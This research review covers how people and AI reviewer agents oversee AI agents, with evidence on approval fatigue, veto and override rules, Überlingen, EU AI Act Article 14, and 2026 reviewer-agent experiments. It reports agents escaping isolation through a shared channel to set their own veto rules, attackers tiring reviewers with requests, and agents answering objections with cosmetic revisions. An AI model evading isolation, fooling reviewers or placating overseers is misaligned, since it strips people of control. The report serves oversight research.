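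Several things may explain why Yan's participants did better than Anthropic's testers. They had only 18 actions to review, the requests described the effects in plain language, and more than a third of the actions went beyond the task. Finding problems often gives a person a reason to keep looking, but in real use an agent may take hundreds of safe actions before a dangerous one.

Yan also tried to reduce the number of approval requests by letting people set rules in advance. One group decided whether the assistant could spend money, send or publish information, delete things, and read private information always, never, or only after asking. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the share of the assistant's unrequested activity that this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that was asked to approve every action.

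Most of the failures came from people's decisions during the simulated day, not from rules that were too permissive. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so assignment was not fully random.

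*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examined how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. A company that automatically widens an agent's permissions after many approvals could therefore be doing so because the agent's adviser was tired.

### Asking less often

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent can be less safe if it sends more of its actions to a person for approval. Each request uses some of the person's attention, so beyond a certain point, extra requests cause the person to miss more dangers than the requests reveal.

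Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a session, five of them dangerous, and a person catches 17 percent of the dangerous actions among the first 50 requests and 5 percent after that, roughly as in Anthropic's test. If the person reviews everything and the dangerous actions are spread evenly, the expected number caught is about 0.3. If a filter sends only the 50 riskiest-looking actions and these include four of the dangerous ones, the expected number rises to about 0.7. The two methods catch the same number if the filter includes, on average, just under two of the five. Both results are too poor for a team to rely on for protection against serious harm.

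Some of the largest suppliers have moved away from asking people about every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants only uncertain or higher-impact actions to go to human reviewers. It also reports that Amazon's agent software can either have a person confirm an action or hand control back so that the person can change the details or add information. The second arrangement is a form of substitution.

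A person can also review the plan before the agent starts. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3 percent of requests for individual actions. Plans may get more attention because they are rarer and easier to relate to what the user wants. Users may also reject a plan over taste, so the higher rejection rate does not prove that they find more dangers.

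Olson and Sarter's results suggest a limit to approving plans in advance. The pilots were worst at noticing when automation carried out an acceptable instruction badly, and that kind of error happens after the plan is approved. A human adviser who approves plans therefore still needs a way to see actions that depart from them. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that requests also show whether an action can be undone, so that people can give more attention to permanent changes.

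Fewer requests might also make an agent harder to attack. The Singapore report cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates that attackers will try to tire reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. An adviser who relies on the agent's own summary has little independence, even if few requests arrive.

### The collision over Überlingen

A human operator may have both a machine adviser and a human one. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying towards the same point over southern Germany at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that uses simple automation, not AI, to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

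A single air traffic controller in Zurich was working at two stations while maintenance limited his radar and telephone systems. He noticed less than a minute before the collision that a Tupolev and a Boeing were converging, and he told the Tupolev to descend. Moments later, the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS command. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, but another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

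The controller did not know which instructions the crews had received from TCAS. If both crews had followed those instructions, the aircraft would have passed safely. They would probably also have passed safely if both crews had ignored TCAS and only the Tupolev had descended, as the controller wanted. The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed the controller.

German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev crew's operating manual emphasised air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. The problem had arisen before, in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners narrowly missed each other after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

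In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the TCAS instruction. Once a crew reports that it is following TCAS, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the conflict is over.

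TCAS takes precedence over the controller because the units on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions, so that one climbs and the other descends, and because they use more recent information than the controller's radar provides. The rule covers only the last moments before a possible collision, and the controller directs the aircraft the rest of the time. A team with an AI adviser and a human adviser could likewise decide in advance who prevails in a particular kind of conflict, but it would need its own evidence to decide in favour of the AI.

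### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act classes some systems used in hiring, law enforcement and electricity supply as high-risk. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

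- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 generally makes an AI adviser's output advisory, because the person overseeing the system can disregard it. The article also lets a human adviser stop an AI operator, but it doesn't generally require the AI to ask before each action. It doesn't require a separate safety adviser or a written reason for every override either. The person who operates the system can also oversee it.

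A provider could supply all of these powers and the overseer could still approve nearly everything. Knowing about over-reliance does not by itself let someone tell good advice from bad, and a stop button helps only if the person notices the problem while the system can still reach a safe state. Testing whether overseers catch planted errors would give better evidence that oversight works than checking that the button exists.

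These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Either person can therefore block action on a match. How much the second check adds depends on whether the second person examines the images afresh or has already seen the AI's answer and the first person's approval.

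## How do teams of AI agents behave under different review powers?

When AI agents fill both roles, researchers can record one review and apply it under several rules, which they cannot do with people. Any difference in the result must come from the reviewer's power, because what the reviewer noticed stays the same.

Few experiments have directly compared the three levels of authority. Lee and colleagues tested an adviser with advisory authority in a simulated control-room team. Averaged over four conditions, the adviser lowered the team's failure rate by about three percentage points for each of two models, but it raised the rate in some conditions. Lee and colleagues reported no results for a soft or hard veto. Most other evidence concerns related powers, such as replacing a decision, sending work back for revision or withholding a required approval.

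### One review under two rules

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, gave a reviewer agent a series of decisions to check. Each decision was a choice among seven options. The choice had first to respect a limit that protected one party, and then to be the best for everyone among the options within that limit. In 96 "spatial" tasks, seven imaginary parties each had a preferred policy, and one party was guaranteed an outcome within a set distance of its own. The best permitted option had the smallest total distance from all seven preferred policies.

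The reviewer recommended an option and filled in a record stating whether the original choice broke the limit, with the relevant figures. Ali then applied two rules to the same response:

- Broad override: the recommendation becomes the decision if the software can read the response. The reviewer may recommend keeping the original choice.
- Evidence gate: the recommendation replaces the decision only if the record correctly shows that the original choice breaks the limit and the replacement respects it. A program checks the figures against the task data.

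Both rules let the reviewer replace a decision as well as veto it. The evidence gate requires the reviewer to justify interfering, whereas a soft veto requires the senior operator to justify going ahead.

Ali tested each rule on correct choices, on choices that broke the limit, and on choices that respected it but were not the best. The reviewers were Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, two small models that anyone can download. Each model replaced 85 of 96 correct decisions with a worse option under broad override, and none under the evidence gate.

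The gate's perfect score is built into its design, because it never lets a reviewer change a choice that stays within the limit. The experiment adds a measurement of that protection's benefits and drawbacks. The balance between them was very different in a second set of 96 tasks, which were about choosing public projects. The choice had to stay within a budget and serve enough of a protected group, and the best option was the one with the largest public benefit.

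| Tasks and reviewer | Correct decisions spoiled by broad override, of 96 | Best options found only by broad override, of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial, Qwen | 85 | 2 |
| Spatial, Mistral | 85 | 6 |
| Projects, Qwen | 57 | 49 |
| Projects, Mistral | 39 | 84 |

The last column covers choices that respected the limits but were not the best. On the project tasks, the gate reduced improvement by 51.0 percentage points with Qwen and 87.5 with Mistral. When the original choice broke a limit, the gate blocked only two of Qwen's successful repairs and none of Mistral's.

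A spoiled decision was worse than the original but not necessarily unsafe. Under broad override, 285 of Mistral's 288 final decisions on the spatial tasks respected the limit, so nearly all its mistaken replacements were permitted options that were not the best. The models also did much better in an earlier version where only one option was within the limit. In that version, Qwen spoiled eight of 96 correct decisions and Mistral five. The models could usually tell whether an option was permitted, and seem to have made mistakes mainly when they had to rank several permitted ones.

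Asking for a fuller record did not reliably help. When the reviewer also had to copy out the recommended option's total distance, Qwen found the best option in 17 of 288 cases instead of 23. Mistral found it in 34 instead of 24, but more of its final decisions broke the limit.

### Weighting by how often each kind of proposal occurs

Which rule works better depends on the proposals the reviewer receives. Let c, v and u be the shares of proposals that are correct, break the limit, or respect it without being the best. Let each d be the gate's advantage over broad override for that kind of proposal, in percentage points. The gate's overall advantage is then:

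c·d(c) + v·d(v) + u·d(u)

With Qwen on the spatial tasks, the gate does 88.5 points better than the other rule on correct proposals, 2.1 points worse on those that could be better, and equally well on violations. The two rules therefore break even when 2.3 percent of the proposals that respect the limit are correct (2.1 ÷ (88.5 + 2.1)), and the gate does better above that share. The break-even share is 6.6 percent for Mistral on the same tasks. On the project tasks, it is 46.2 percent for Qwen and 68.3 percent for Mistral.

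Ali also had each model make its own proposals on the spatial tasks and then review them in a separate session. Qwen made 8 correct proposals, 14 that broke the limit and 74 that could have been better. Mistral's counts were 4, 3 and 89. Most of the proposals that could have been better took the first duty too far by choosing whatever suited the protected party best.

Qwen's share of correct decisions (8 of 82, or 9.8 percent) was above its break-even share, while Mistral's (4 of 93, or 4.3 percent) was below. The results agreed with the formula. With Qwen, broad override corrected two decisions but spoiled seven of the eight correct ones, while the gate corrected one and spoiled none. With Mistral, broad override corrected six decisions and spoiled all four correct ones, while the gate changed nothing, so broad override produced two more correct decisions than the gate.

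The formula counts every missed best option equally, however bad the chosen option is. A team that cares mainly about staying within the limit might therefore prefer the gate even where it scores worse by this formula. For the models' own proposals, the gate raised the share of decisions within the limit by 7.3 percentage points with Qwen and 1.0 with Mistral. All these shares come from one prompt and one kind of task, so a team would have to measure its own.

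### Letting the reviewer leave a decision alone

The reviewers may have changed so many correct decisions because the form always called for a recommendation. Ali therefore repeated 48 of the spatial tasks with a form that let the reviewer retain, replace or escalate the decision, but neither model ever escalated one.

Using the same form, Qwen left most decisions unchanged, while Mistral changed almost all of them. Qwen kept all 48 correct decisions, but it also kept all 48 that could have been better and 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced all 48 correct decisions with worse ones, three of which broke the limit. It repaired 47 of the 48 violations. Of the 48 decisions that could have been better, it changed 30 to the best option and five to options that broke the limit. Adding the evidence gate made no difference with Qwen. With Mistral, the gate preserved all 48 correct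 decisions and prevented the five new violations, but also prevented the 30 improvements.

The expected-loss model gives a rough estimate of how these reviewers would do with a hard veto, if every replacement counts as an objection and only violations count as unsafe. Qwen then has a detection rate of 60 percent and a false-objection rate of zero. Mistral's rates are both about 98 percent, so it would score higher on a test of detection alone, even though its objections carry almost no information. In the invented example, if a needless stop causes a loss of 10 units, the expected loss is 7.9 with Qwen and 10.0 with Mistral. If a needless stop causes a loss of 500 units, the expected loss is still 7.9 with Qwen but about 480 with Mistral, compared with 20 with no adviser.

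That conversion is only an illustration, because reviewers might respond differently if they could block a decision but not replace it. Ali is the study's only author, and both models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The tasks were synthetic tables with seven options and a known right answer, and real control rooms seldom have either a fixed set of options or a known answer. A program can check whether a plan exceeds a budget, but it could not have confirmed the adviser's diagnosis of a leak in the reactor example. An evidence gate might therefore have rejected a correct warning.

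### Sending work back

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested a milder power. Teams of five agents (Researcher, Analyst, Writer, Critic and Manager) wrote two business reports about each of 43 laptops, with the same models in the same roles both times. For one report, the Manager could send any agent's work back for revision, up to twice in total. For the other, the Manager could only comment. The Critic reviewed the draft in both cases.

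Letting the Manager send work back made the reports slightly worse. A panel of five models rated their usefulness at 4.62 out of 5, compared with 4.72 when the Manager could only comment. They were also somewhat less clear and took 51.5 percent more tokens, the units of text that models process. Two people who compared 20 pairs of reports also favoured the comment-only reports overall but disagreed with each other, so the panel may have penalised a style that human readers do not mind.

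The difference seems to arise during revision. First drafts in the two versions were statistically indistinguishable, but final reports from teams whose Manager could send work back had 53 percent more hedging words such as "may" and "could". The typical revised draft kept 88 percent of the previous text. The Writer responded to criticism by softening its claims and adding qualifications, without rethinking the analysis. In the 11 runs where the Manager never used that power, the reports were no worse than those from the other version.

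Agachan and colleagues conclude that this authority improves work when the Manager can verify it and does harm otherwise. The experiment supports only the claim about harm. The Manager could verify only the laptops' specifications, and 85 of the 86 reports already had all of them right, so the Manager had almost nothing to improve.

The Manager was also in charge of the workflow, whereas a safety adviser normally checks someone more senior. The result is still relevant to a soft veto, because an operator agent could answer an objection in the same way, by adding a caution to its plan without removing the dangerous step. The log would then show a revised plan and a satisfied adviser. Someone would have to compare the actions in the original and revised plans to catch this.

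### A separate check or another holder of power?

Adding a reviewer agent to a team does not always add a check. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two cases. If an action now requires the new agent's approval, authority is more separated. If the new agent can carry out the action by itself, authority is replicated, and the team has one more agent that could do harm.

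Researchers examined 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. For each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, they identified the smallest group of participants who could cause it. A participant could be the user, the main AI assistant or an AI reviewer.

Switching on a reviewer model in Gemini CLI left the same 552 outcomes possible, but in the most permissive mode it raised the average number of participants needed from 1.01 to 1.99. Eleven outcomes did not require the reviewer's consent because they were complete before the review took place. All the others did, which amounts to a hard veto in that configuration.

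In the Codex mode where a model takes the user's place in approving requests, 279 outcomes required the assistant and the reviewer together, but the reviewer could bring about 134 other outcomes on its own. A designer who wants an AI adviser as separate from operations as the original shift technical advisor would have to remove the reviewer's ability to bring about outcomes alone.

Extra assistants mostly duplicated the main assistant's powers. If Codex's main assistant started ten more, for example, that would add ten agents able to act but no additional check. The names of modes could also be misleading. OpenCode's planning mode restricts file editing, but a single participant could still use other permitted routes to bring about any of the same 537 outcomes as in normal mode.

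Agents may also create powers that nobody gave them. Ali cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a shared channel, where they adopted their own rules for assigning, vetoing and stopping work.

Chen and colleagues measured who could act or block actions, not how often a reviewer would block a dangerous one. Their method counts a reviewer as separate even if it approves everything or is a copy of the assistant. A reviewer's usefulness depends on whether it defers to the agent it checks and whether the two make the same mistakes.

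### Do AI agents defer to rank?

An AI adviser may have learned from human writing that juniors defer to seniors, but the evidence conflicts. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of five agents handling clinical cases, where the third agent made a biased recommendation. In some runs, the prompt told the last two agents that the third was highly experienced, but also warned them that authorities can be wrong. Such prompts switched the chain between making no errors and always being wrong, although the recommendation stayed the same.

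By contrast, *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found that rank hardly mattered. Eight models went along with a stated norm 80 to 88 percent of the time, and a casual remark from a few colleagues had about as much effect as an order from senior management.

Part of the explanation may be that agents yield to whoever refuses to change position. *Belief in Authority* (2026) studied discussions among agents with different role labels. Agents with authoritative roles kept their positions, while those playing members of the general public gradually came to agree with them. The same pattern appeared when the researchers controlled what the agents said, so the labels alone could produce it. If this holds in operating teams, the instructions an adviser receives about when to stand firm could matter as much as its rank. None of these experiments gave the junior agent a veto.

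Senior agents can defer too. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated how a scientific conference chooses papers. One agent, the area chair, read a paper and its reviews and recommended a decision. Another, the program chair, read the same material and made the final decision. In the main test, three vague reviews argued against the conference's real decision on the paper, and one detailed review argued for it.

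The program chair decided second and had full power to overrule the area chair, but agreed with it in 933 of 944 cases. When instructed to decide independently and to overrule recommendations based only on vote counts, it still agreed in 891 of 939. This does not prove that it deferred to the area chair, because it could have read the same material and reached the same view by itself.

The two chairs sided with the vague majority in 48 percent of cases under the basic instructions and 28 percent under the fuller ones. Some of those decisions were reasonable, since agents that saw only the paper also disagreed with the conference 31 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues estimate that the reviews made the chairs about 17 percentage points more likely to side with the majority under the basic instructions, and that the fuller instructions removed this effect.

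Senior agents did much better when they could check a claim against a record. In simulated court cases, the researchers planted a false statement about the case's history in one side's argument. The agent acting as judge repeated it as fact in only 2.9 percent of 3,832 rulings, though it may sometimes have remembered the real case instead of checking. Under the basic instructions, the judge openly corrected the false statement in only 9 percent of rulings, and the fuller instructions raised this to 25 percent. Other agents on a team would learn little from a senior agent that silently ignores a mistake.

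### Do the reviewer and the operator make the same mistakes?

A reviewer that never defers may still make the same errors as the operator. Li and Hai found this problem was worst in repeated samples from a single model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, looked for it in reviews of longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were deliberately added to each. Several models then reviewed them, including Claude in fresh sessions without the original conversation.

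In the first run of each reviewer, two fresh sessions of Claude together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one session of Claude and one of GPT-5.4, a model from a different developer, together found 85. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 45 to 57 percent of the errors and pairs of Claude sessions found 30 to 43 percent.

The gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two sessions of GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be chance. A weaker model from another developer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better overall than Claude reviewing its own work. The two reviewers in the mixed pair also tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 of the 150 errors instead of 85.

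Song's study also has a single author, and it used an unaudited program to match findings to the planted errors. The program may have scored some of Claude's reviews too low, because many were in English while the answer key was in Korean. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain.

Other work suggests that strong models can make quite different errors as reviewers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models judge whether agents' work met written requirements. The errors of three leading models from different developers overlapped by only 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. Li and Hai found much stronger correlations, but they used a different measure and different tasks. A team therefore has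 to measure how much its models' errors overlap on the kind of decision it makes.

Choosing a different model does not help if both models read the same bad data. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a worker and a judge that agree because both rely on one outdated source. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes model independence from source independence. It cites a proof by Bara that anyone who sees only the reviewers' reports cannot tell real corroboration from several reports based on the same evidence. An AI adviser should therefore name its sources when it approves a decision as well as when it objects.

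Seeing the operator's reasoning may also affect the reviewer's judgement. Song describes an earlier pilot, not peer-reviewed, in which agents worked in a chain as worker, verifier and director. When the later agents could see earlier conclusions, they only confirmed them. Hiding the operator's conclusion from an AI adviser until it has formed its own might protect its judgement, much as a separate room seemed to protect the human adviser's judgement at Halden.

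### When the reviewer gives no usable answer

AI reviewers sometimes crash, run out of time or produce text the software cannot read. In Song's experiment, this happened in 14 of 540 sessions with models other than Claude. The team's software then has to treat the missing answer as either an approval or an objection, the same choice a plant faces when its manager does not answer the phone.

*Viva La Vida* (2026) describes agents that searched for proofs of unsolved mathematical problems. Critics running on several models had to approve a proof unanimously, so each had a hard veto, and a technical error counted as a refusal. The paper attributes verification failures to these two rules together and reports that the verifier's faulty output also contaminated the memory that guided later attempts. With five critics and the failure rate from Song's experiment, technical errors alone would block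 about 12 percent of valid proofs if the errors were independent.

Ali's software did the opposite and let the original decision stand whenever it could not read the review. With the longer form, it could not read 38 of Mistral's 288 reviews, so about one decision in eight went ahead without a working check. Whichever default a team chooses, the log should record a missing answer as missing. Otherwise, a reviewer crash looks like an approval under Ali's default and a rejection in the proof search.
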